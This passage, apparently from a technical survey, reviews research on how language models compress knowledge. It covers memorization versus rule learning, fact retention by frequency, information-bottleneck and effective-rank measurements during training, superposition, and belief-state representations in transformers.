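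### Whether a shortage of room produces rules

Song and Ye's main experiment tested whether capacity determines when a network finds a rule. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number. A network can learn the general procedure or memorize the answers in its training set. Their larger networks showed "grokking", or delayed generalization, getting the training examples right first and new examples only later.

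Networks somewhat larger than needed to memorize all the training answers still generalized without delay, so capacity alone does not determine the size at which grokking begins. For p = 107, the training answers would amount to about 38,000 bits if they were random. A network with capacity for nearly three times that much still generalized without delay in at least one of ten runs.

Song and Ye explain this by comparing how quickly networks memorize and generalize. Both processes get faster as networks grow, but memorization speeds up more, so above a certain size it finishes first. They timed memorization on random data and generalization on the division task, then found the network size at which the two took equally long. Across ten primes, the order of these sizes almost perfectly matched the order of the sizes at which grokking began, although grokking began in networks about a third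 smaller than predicted. In this task, the smaller networks probably found the rule because it was quicker to learn than the individual examples. These are tiny networks on an artificial problem, and nobody has measured the relative speeds of the two processes in this way in a large language model.

Training settings can also affect whether a model exploits a regularity in its data. Some of Basareh and colleagues' datasets had regularities, such as listing every sibling relationship in both directions. Transformers needed fewer dimensions for these datasets than for random facts when the researchers searched thoroughly for good training settings, but not when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size.

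A model may also store details that its task doesn't require. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition, once by imitating given answers and once by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained by imitation held about three times as much information specific to its training examples.

### Facts that no rule can supply

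Some information can't be compressed into a shorter description. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calls facts "incompressible" if nobody could derive them from other facts or from regularities in language. For example, general knowledge might narrow a university's founding year to about 500 possibilities, but specifying the right one still takes log2 500, or about 9 bits. In a small demonstration in *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model with 1,930 weights recalled 8.2% of the facts about capital cities, while one with 6,220 weights recalled them all.

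A fact such as a founding year is true whether or not it appears in the training data, but no rule produces it, so it doesn't fit neatly as either a general rule or a stored instance. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the information a model retains into three parts: reusable rules, "atomic" facts that the rules do not determine, and excess memorization, which records the particular examples in the training set. All three share the model's limited capacity, so rules can crowd out facts even in a model with no excess memorization.

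Xu and colleagues also prove that storing too little information about each fact forces a model to make errors. Suppose that true claims follow no pattern and are rare among plausible ones. A model that retains b bits per true claim and accepts every true claim must also accept at least a fraction 2^−b of the false ones. With 5 bits per birthday, that is 1 in 32, or about 11 of the 364 wrong dates for each person. Getting this below one wrong date takes about 8.5 bits, which is log2 365, the number of bits needed to store the date itself. Requiring more confidence before accepting a claim reduces these errors, but the model then rejects some true claims.

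### Which facts survive

Which facts a model keeps depends largely on how often they appear in the training text. Storing a founding year can save about 9 bits each time it appears, so storing one that appears 1,000 times can save 1,000 times as much as storing one that appears once. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the expected size of a fact's effect on the weights during training is proportional to its frequency, so common facts affect the weights steadily, while rare facts have only a few erratic effects.

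Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. They then checked automatically whether the references were real. For the 16 models in their main analysis, which had between 1 and 405 billion weights, they fitted

quality = σ(α log10 P + β log10 S + γ),

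where P is the number of weights, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation in quality. Within the Llama family, a tenfold larger model scored about 0.22 higher. Across families, a topic with ten times as many publications scored about 0.08 higher. The number of publications is an imperfect stand-in for frequency in the training text, because a larger field also has more distinct papers to recall.

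Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. On the third tier, models with fewer than a billion weights scored close to zero and the largest scored up to 97%. Letting models reason before they answered added 2.3 points on average but did not help on the most obscure tier, which is consistent with reasoning helping models retrieve facts they have stored but not ones they lack.

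Li uses the relationship in reverse to estimate undisclosed model sizes. The method relies on models of known size and does not independently measure bits per parameter. Its estimates are also imprecise. For example, the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Refusals can badly distort the results. The estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion weights for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the newer model refusing more questions.

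Newer models do not seem to fit more obscure facts into the same number of weights. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores on these facts rose by 0.13 points a month among models of the same size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One published estimate is that models' capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that applied to these facts, scores would have risen by 1.29 points a month. Li concludes that developers can compress skills such as reasoning into fewer weights, but not facts. That is plausible, though the flat trend might also reflect a shift in training data towards mathematics and code.

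Facts also share the model's capacity with everything else in the training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special token in front of each useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. A website's name at the top of a page might work similarly, in which case how well a model stores a fact would depend on its source as well as its frequency.

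Verbatim passages take up more storage than individual facts. At 0.55 bits per byte, 100 tokens of ordinary prose take about 220 bits, as much as two dozen founding years. Storing a passage can still be worthwhile if it recurs in the training data. Earlier research that Smith and colleagues review found that models reproduce more training text when they are larger and when passages are repeated more often. But a model that has memorized a passage can't always use the facts in it. In earlier work that Allen-Zhu and Li describe, models that had seen each biography in only one wording could memorize the text but almost never answer questions about the person, while models that had seen the same facts in varied wordings could answer them.

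### The weights and the prompt

Patel's ratio of 35 million for Llama-3-70B compares the space that the key-value cache uses per prompt token with the space that the weights use per training token. The capacity measurements let us compare information instead. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the weights hold about 0.017 bits per training token, while a prompt token carries at most 17 bits, so the ratio is only about 1,000. It falls to about 130 if we count only the information that the model could not already predict, which is roughly 2 bits per token.

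The tokens of a 128,000-token prompt would fit into about 270 kilobytes, while the cache for them takes up 42 gigabytes. The extra space makes the information quick to access. The weights probably won't retain a founding year in usable form if it occurs only once in the training text, but every attention layer can read a year mentioned once in the prompt.

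## Whether internal representations become compact during training

Researchers test whether a model's representations become compact, as premise 3 requires, by estimating either how much information the vectors carry about the text or how many directions they vary in.

Conklin explains in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* why compactness might matter. A lossless format keeps every detail, so two slightly different recordings of the same song can share almost no bits. A lossy format discards details its purpose doesn't require, which places similar things close together. A language model that discarded detail in this way could treat an unfamiliar prompt like the familiar ones near it.

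### The information bottleneck

The mutual information between two quantities is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let X be a model's input, Z its representation of that input, and Y what it has to predict. Information bottleneck theory compares the representation's complexity, I(X;Z), with its expressivity, I(Y;Z).

Suppose X is one of eight equally likely words. Four of them are always followed by a noun and the other four by a verb, and the model only has to predict whether a noun or a verb comes next.

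| What the representation keeps | Complexity, bits | Expressivity, bits |
|---|---|---|
| The exact word | 3 | 1 |
| Whether a noun or a verb follows | 1 | 1 |
| A detail unrelated to what follows | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The best representation minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z),

where β sets how much a bit of prediction is worth. In this example, keeping the noun-or-verb distinction is worthwhile once β exceeds 1, and keeping the exact word never is. Varying β traces a frontier of optimal representations. Expressivity can't exceed complexity, because the representation learns about Y only through X.

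In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that neural networks approach this frontier in two phases. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) describes a fitting phase that increases the information about both input and target, followed by a much longer compression phase that discards input information that doesn't help with the target. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks in 2017 and credited the compression phase with the networks' ability to generalise. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) calls the compression surprising, since training didn't explicitly reward it, and doubts that it causes generalisation.

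Saxe and colleagues traced the compression to the networks' activation functions, according to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020). The original networks used tanh, which pushes large inputs towards −1 or 1. As the weights grow, more outputs fall close to these two values, so sorting the outputs into bins gives a lower estimate of the information in them. Networks with activation functions that do not flatten out at both ends showed no compression phase. Saxe and colleagues also found that deep linear networks could generalise without compression.

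*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld et al., 2018) raised a more basic problem. In a network with no randomness and a strictly increasing activation function, I(X;Z) cannot change during training, because two inputs whose vectors differ only in the tenth decimal place are distinguishable in principle. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had measured clustering, the tendency of vectors to fall into the same bins.

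Later experiments did not settle the dispute. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found compression in networks without saturating activation functions, but the amount varied greatly with a network's random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. The two phases are therefore not a general law of training, and any measured compression depends partly on how finely researchers measure it.

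### Estimating information in a large model

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in large language models. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each model, using at most 512 tokens of each, and recorded the vector for every token at every layer. Ordinary binning would take too much memory at this scale, so they used a softened version called soft entropy:

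1. Scale every vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Pick 100 reference directions at random.
3. Compare each vector with all 100 and convert the similarities into proportions that add up to one.
4. Average these proportions over all tokens, compute the entropy of the result, and divide by log 100 so that the maximum is 1.

The average over layers is the model's entropy, H(Z). Repeating the calculation for only those tokens that share a label x gives H(Z | x), and the complexity is

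I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z | x).

If all the vectors for "bank" point in nearly the same direction, H(Z | bank) is low, which raises the complexity. If they are as spread out as the vectors for all words together, "bank" adds nothing to the complexity.

Ideally X would be the whole preceding text, but most long stretches occur only once, which leaves nothing to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore used n-grams, short runs of tokens, as labels. X is the current token, alone or with up to three tokens before it, and Y is an equally short run of the tokens that follow. Y can include more than the next token because later tokens attend to earlier ones, so training also adjusts earlier vectors to reduce errors in later predictions.

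The main experiments used OLMo2 7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. With single-token labels, the model's expressivity rose first. Around the time the loss began to level off, complexity started to fall while expressivity held steady, and this slow compression took up most of pretraining. With labels of three or four tokens, complexity and expressivity both fell, and their ratio came closer to 1. The 32B version followed a similar path. The 1B version completed the initial expansion but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the line where expressivity equals complexity.

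The researchers also compared 47 open-weight models with their average scores on six benchmarks, using single-token labels.

| Measure | Rank correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

The last measure is how much information a model's vectors carry about whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. It predicted scores better than the ratio did, so which information a model keeps may matter more than how efficiently it does so. The ratio had a correlation of only 0.07 with how well models followed precise instructions. The 47 models come from six families whose members share much of their data and design, so they amount to fewer than 47 independent cases.

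Low complexity can come from mixing in context as well as from discarding information. The better models devoted a smaller share of their information to the current token and a larger share to the few tokens before it. A model that mixes more context into its vector for "bank" will have lower single-token complexity even if it discards no information overall.

### How close the models are to optimal

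Conklin and colleagues conclude that pretraining approaches optimal compression, but they measure this against the line where expressivity equals complexity. The true frontier can lie below that line, and they could compute it only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. Using the line doesn't make the models look closer to optimal than they are, because a representation close to the line must be at least as close to a frontier beneath it.

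The short labels are a bigger problem. Expressivity can't exceed complexity if the vector depends only on X, but here the vector can depend on hundreds of tokens while X covers at most four. Useful information from fifty tokens earlier could raise expressivity without raising complexity. So the line isn't a strict limit, and a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the model has kept only useful information. Some estimates with four-token labels appear to cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

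The objection from Goldfeld and colleagues also applies here. With 100 reference directions, soft entropy measures how vectors cluster at a coarse resolution, and it ignores their lengths. The expansion and later contraction are probably real changes in that clustering, since they also appeared with 50 reference directions and on two other collections of text. But finer distinctions between vectors could remain when soft entropy falls, and later layers could still use them.

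### Counting directions with effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions a set of vectors uses. Researchers first compute the covariance matrix of the vectors. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions of variation, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. If p_i is direction i's share of the total variance, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

It runs from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to the full number of dimensions, when the variance is evenly spread. With four dimensions:

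| Shares of variance, % | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4.00 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 2.56 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 2.00 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 1.18 |

The vectors in the last row have the lowest effective rank, but they still vary in all four directions. If a model can reliably detect small differences, the three directions with the least variation could hold most of the information it needs.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked effective rank in the OLMo-2 models and in Pythia, a family of open models made for research. At each point in training they passed 15,000 web texts through the model and took the last layer's vector for the final token of each. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases:

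- In the "warmup" phase, while the learning rate was still rising, the vectors collapsed onto a few directions. OLMo-2 7B's output at this stage was repetitive and ignored its context.
- In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the effective rank grew two- to threefold.
- In the "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrated in the dominant directions and the effective rank fell.

The pattern also appeared in the intermediate layers, and in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion weights. In OLMo-2 7B, the representations expanded and contracted again later in training, so the pattern isn't always a single cycle.

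To see what the models learned in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a lookup model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. That run was five tokens or shorter in 89% of cases, so agreement with the lookup model mostly reflects memorised short phrases. Agreement rose as the representations expanded, peaked late in that phase, and then levelled off or declined slightly.

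Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both the expansion and the contraction. On TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself, most of the improvement came suddenly during the contraction. Li and colleagues suggest that models first learn short-range statistics and then learn to use longer contexts. The timing is consistent with this, but many things change together during training, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

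The contraction has a less flattering explanation in their mathematical model, a linear network trained with cross-entropy loss to classify examples, where classes stand in for tokens. The network separates common classes first. It separates rare classes later, reusing existing directions because it has fewer dimensions than classes. Directions grow in proportion to their current size, so the largest grow fastest and the effective rank falls. The contraction disappears if all classes are equally common, if there are nearly as many dimensions as classes, or if squared error replaces cross-entropy.

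The mathematical analysis assumes that learning one example does not affect the output for any other. Under this assumption, the network has no general rule to discover, but its representations still contract. If the same mechanism operates in real language models, unequal word frequencies and a shortage of dimensions could cause some of their contraction, whether or not the models are learning general rules.

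### Removing the dominant directions

Li and colleagues tested whether useful knowledge lies in the few highest-variance directions of models' representations. They measured accuracy on SciQ after removing those directions, and again after keeping only those directions. If the knowledge lies there, accuracy should be low in the first case and fairly high in the second. Each SciQ question has four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25.

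| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.970 | 0.308 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.906 | 0.327 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.835 | 0.318 |

The result was close to the opposite. OLMo-2 7B lost almost no accuracy when its top 10 directions were removed, and it did worse than chance when only those 10 were kept. With only the top 50, it scored barely above chance. The directions that dominate the effective rank are therefore nearly irrelevant to this test, and the information needed for it lies among the thousands of directions with less variance. These models resemble the last row of the four-dimensional example.

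This rules out the simple interpretation that contraction gathers a model's knowledge into a few dominant dimensions. However, Li and colleagues either removed the highest-variance directions or kept only those, so a fairly small set of low-variance directions might still be enough for SciQ. Testing this would require choosing directions by their effect on the answers.

### Changes after pretraining

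Compactness also changes when developers train a model further after pretraining. Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of a model with 8 billion weights rose during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, rose again during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

The drop in effective rank during reinforcement learning coincided with mixed changes in performance. On problems from a mathematics competition, the final model was more likely than its predecessor to find a correct solution within 16 attempts, but less likely to find one within 256. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more reliable at the kinds of solutions it already tended to produce and less likely to produce others.

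A falling rank can also be a sign of forgetting. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) retrained the small language model Qwen3-0.6B to forecast numerical time series. The effective rank of its representations on ordinary text dropped from about 165 to about 25, while its perplexity on text rose. The representations became more compact because the model was losing its ability to handle language.

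### Why the studies disagree about small models

Conklin and colleagues report that models below 7 billion weights struggle to compress, but Li and colleagues found a compression phase even below 1 billion. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of small models. Every Pythia model saw about 300 billion tokens, while OLMo2 1B saw 4 trillion. Conklin and colleagues' results for additional models suggest that the amount of data per weight matters more than size.

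| Model | Training tokens per weight | Late training, by Conklin and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | 214 | Compresses |
| OLMo2 7B | About 570 | Compresses |
| OLMo2 1B | 4,000 | Drifts away from the line |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | About 6,500 | Fails to approach the line |

The two studies agree on Pythia 1.4B. They are also compatible on OLMo2 1B, whose effective rank increased with further pretraining, according to Li and colleagues. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to compress data of a given complexity, and they consider Pythia 6.9B undertrained. Five models trained on different data can't establish the pattern, but it conflicts with a simple version of compression pressure in which limited capacity is enough to make representations compact. If that version were right, the models trained on the most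 text per weight should have become the most compact.

The remaining disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of Pythia 6.9B's representations fell while the model was still expanding by Conklin and colleagues' measure. Stretching the dominant direction of a set of vectors tenfold lowers their effective rank without destroying any information about the text. The vectors also differ, because Li and colleagues' main results use only the final token at the last layer, while Conklin and colleagues average over all tokens and layers.

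### Whether compactness predicts performance

Another problem with comparing finished models is that training settings can affect both their geometry and their performance. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding weights, varying the settings systematically. They focused on the effective rank of the output matrix, which converts the final vectors into scores for each token.

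Models with a higher rank in this matrix generally had a lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But larger batches (more text per training step) consistently raised the rank, while the loss improved up to a point and then got worse. Very weak weight decay lowered the rank, yet the smallest models did best with it. Controlling for training settings shrank the correlation to −0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

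Earlier work attributed the decline of some small Pythia models late in training to low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-weight model in almost the same way as one of these, and it neither collapsed in rank nor got worse. Another version, trained on less text in smaller batches, reached a much lower rank and still did not get worse, so low rank alone does not cause the decline.

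The final-layer representations, which are closer to what Li and colleagues measured, at first showed the opposite pattern, in which lower rank went with lower loss (a correlation of 0.77). This correlation also fell close to zero (−0.12) after the same controls. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing geometry only between models trained under matched settings.

This criticism applies more to comparisons between models, such as Conklin and colleagues' study of 47 models, than to Li and colleagues' training curves, which each follow a single model. Conklin and colleagues accounted for model size but not for batch size or weight decay. However, Kulkarni and colleagues did not test the information measures, and their models are tiny. Even among these, batch size had less effect on the rank of the output matrix in the larger models.

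A better test is to change what a model learns and see whether its compactness changes. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a model with 254 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Other models started with different data, such as nested brackets, or went straight to ordinary text. Later in training, the model that began with logic had the lowest effective rank.

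| First stage of training | Final perplexity on text | Average accuracy on 17 tasks | Relative loss of accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3% | 24.7% |
| Nested brackets | 11.07 | 80.3% | 22.0% |
| Logical derivations | 11.07 | 87.4% | 14.4% |

The logic-trained model tolerated pruning better when 40% of the weights were set to zero, which is some evidence that a network with compact representations can also have a shorter description. Cheng and colleagues completed only one full run for each condition, and the logical derivations may have improved accuracy and lowered the rank separately. But the model that began with brackets and the one that began with logic had the same perplexity, so they compressed the text equally well even though they differed in how compact their representations were and in what they could do.

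## How compressed knowledge is laid out inside the model

Effective rank measures how many directions a model's vectors use, but not what those directions represent. Premise 3 also requires the representations to be structured. Much of the evidence for this structure comes from small networks trained on artificial data, because researchers then know exactly what there is to represent.

### Storing more features than dimensions

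A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as whether a text is in French. In a linear representation, each feature has its own direction, and the model's vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by how active its feature is. If all the directions had to be perpendicular, a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions could hold only 4,096 features. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which interfere slightly with each other.

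Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to analyse completely. Each network takes in n feature values, x, squeezes them into m dimensions and tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, b is a set of adjustable offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When only feature i is active, the output for another feature j depends on the dot product W_i · W_j. The dot product is zero when the two directions are perpendicular, and any other value is interference.

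Suppose a network has to store three equally important features in two dimensions, and each feature is either 0 or 1. It could give two of them a dimension each and drop the third. It could also place three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, forming a triangle, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. With the offsets at zero, the triangle gives these results:

| Active features | Values before ReLU | Output | Squared error |
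|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered exactly, because ReLU removes the negative interference. Errors appear only when features are active together. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the triangle's average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Dropping the third feature and always outputting its average value gives an error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.05, the error is 0.004 for the triangle and 0.048 for dropping a feature. At p = 0.5, the errors are 0.56 and 0.25, and they are equal at p = 1/3. Sharing dimensions therefore gives a lower error when features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

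The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained behaved much like this. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions where possible, and features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones. Without ReLU, superposition was never beneficial. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly peculiar to the toy networks, but the basic trade-off should apply more widely. Large models also have much more room for superposition, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

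Superposition is a kind of compactness that effective rank does not detect. Three features arranged as a triangle fit in two dimensions, but their variance is spread evenly over both, so the effective rank is 2, the highest possible.

### Superposition and model size

Loss falls along a fairly regular curve as models get larger. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that interference explains much of this. When many vectors of length 1 are spread evenly through an m-dimensional space, the average squared dot product of two of them is about 1/m. Doubling the model's width therefore halves the squared interference.

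They tested the idea in a toy network similar to Elhage and colleagues', with some features much more common than others. Strong weight decay made the network represent only the most common features, and its loss then depended on how often the missing ones occurred. When they weakened the weight decay, or reversed it so that it pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, the network represented all the features. Its loss then fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. At the same width, networks with more superposition had a lower loss. Weight decay was a possible source of simplicity under premise 2, but here it worked by making the network leave out the rarer features.

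For real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the output matrix as its direction. They examined four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted

loss = C/m^a + L₀,

where L₀ covers everything that does not depend on model size, and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. By this estimate, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on size.

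The exponent is close to the predicted value of 1, but this is not strong evidence that interference is the cause. Randomly chosen directions would also have squared overlaps of about 1/m, so the measurement doesn't show that training found a particularly good arrangement. Wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues argue only informally that the loss from limited depth should shrink at a similar rate. Their toy network has no transformer layers.

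Superposition also makes models harder to study. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls interference a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one prompt to explaining its circuits in general.

### Quantities on curves

Models represent some things along more than one direction. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for directions that control whether a model accepts a simple statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". In Qwen2.5-7B, they found five perpendicular directions, and removing any sampled mixture of them from the activations made the model give the wrong answer. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the success rate fell from 100% with one direction to 27% with five.

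Quantities with many possible values pose a different problem. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how long the earlier lines were and whether the next word will fit.

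The researchers averaged the model's early activations for each count from 1 to 150 characters. The averages lay along a twisting, helix-like curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A straight line would use only one dimension, but neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the vectors for high counts became extremely long. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant counts distinguishable. Its ripples make some distant counts slightly similar, which is a form of interference.

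The shape also helps with the calculation:

1. Attention heads in the first layers add up the lengths of the tokens in the line, which builds the curve for the current count.
2. Later heads rotate this curve against a similar curve for line width. Each head then attends most strongly to the previous line break when the current line is a certain number of characters short of full.
3. Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output gives a precise estimate of the characters remaining.
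4. The model places this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

A boundary derived from average activations ranked real line breaks above other positions 91% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the curve and found that it does. In a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters, they replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with its average for other character counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line. Removing that part altogether raised the loss mainly where the next token was a line break.

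This is the clearest example of a compact, organised representation in a full-scale language model, but character counting is unusually easy to study because researchers can label every position with the correct count. Gurnee and colleagues expect the method to be much harder to apply to concepts with no obvious numerical scale. They also found that a linear probe, a simple regression from activations to a number, could predict the count almost perfectly. That result alone might have led someone to conclude, mistakenly, that the model stores the count along a straight line.

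### Which histories a predictor can merge

Unlike these cases, the theory of optimal prediction gives a general account of what a model should represent to predict well. Two histories are predictively equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for every possible continuation. A predictor can treat equivalent histories as the same without losing accuracy, but merging histories that imply different probabilities for any continuation will eventually make its predictions worse.

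Suppose a process has two hidden states, P and Q, and emits one token per step. In state P it emits "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2. In state Q these probabilities are reversed. After each token it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who sees only the tokens can't know the state, but can keep a belief state, the probability distribution over the hidden states given the tokens seen so far.

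Suppose the observer starts with even odds and sees "a":

1. Multiply each state's probability by its probability of emitting "a". This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for P and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for Q.
2. Divide by the total, which gives 0.8 and 0.2.
3. Allow for a possible switch. The new probability of P is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The observer now gives "a" a probability of 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644 of coming next. For any number of states, the same update is

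η′ = ηT⁽ᵃ⁾ / (ηT⁽ᵃ⁾1),

where η is the row of current probabilities and each entry of T⁽ᵃ⁾ is the probability of emitting "a" while moving from one particular state to another. The column of ones, 1, adds up the entries so that the division makes the new probabilities total one.

This observer needs only one number, the probability of P, however long the history is. Many histories can lead to the same number. For example, if the process never switched, "a", "aab" and "baa" would all give P a probability of 0.8, so the observer could forget which had occurred.

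A predictor may also have to store information that doesn't affect the next token but does affect later ones. For example, suppose a process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the predictor needs both to predict the third.

### Belief states in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers track belief states. They trained a small transformer on sequences from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states has two free numbers, so every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal within this triangle.

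The researchers then fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The match improved during training, and a map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent all the activations to the middle of the triangle, so regression alone could not have produced the fractal.

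They also used a version of the process with two random bits and a third that depends on them. It has five hidden states but 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities, so a network that stored only its next prediction would not need to separate them. But distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

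In this second process, the whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers. The final layer can discard distinctions that don't matter for the next token, because later tokens can still attend to earlier layers' results. A study that examines only the last layer, as some studies of compactness do, could therefore miss part of what a model has computed about its context.

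The theory specifies which information a perfect predictor needs, but it doesn't require the network to arrange that information linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the two-random-bits process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. The linear arrangement in trained networks is an experimental finding. The study did not test whether the networks use these representations to update their beliefs.

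### How attention approximates the update

The update rule processes tokens one at a time, but an attention layer processes them all at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 overcomes this mismatch.

An attention head can easily add up separate contributions from earlier tokens. The researchers therefore derived a constrained update, which starts from the belief an observer would hold with no context and adds a correction for each token:

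P(S) + Σ [P(S | token s) − P(S)].

S is the current hidden state. Each correction is the change that one token would justify if it were the only one the observer had seen. Older tokens have smaller corrections, since the process may have changed state since then. In the two-state example, a correction shrinks to 0.8 of its size with each further step. The constrained update would give these results:

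| Tokens seen | Correct probability of P | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| a, b | 0.433 | 0.452 |
| a, a | 0.835 | 0.932 |
| a, a, a | 0.862 | 1.086 |

The sum overcounts repeated evidence, and after three a's it is no longer a possible probability. A later step has to correct it.

In the trained networks, the activations after attention formed a fractal that closely matched the constrained update for a middle range of Mess3 settings. The MLP then stretched and compressed this fractal into the pattern of correct beliefs. The attention weights fell with distance at the predicted rate. In one process, the weight was multiplied by 0.55 for each token of distance, so a token three steps back had about 17% of the weight it would have had without this decay.

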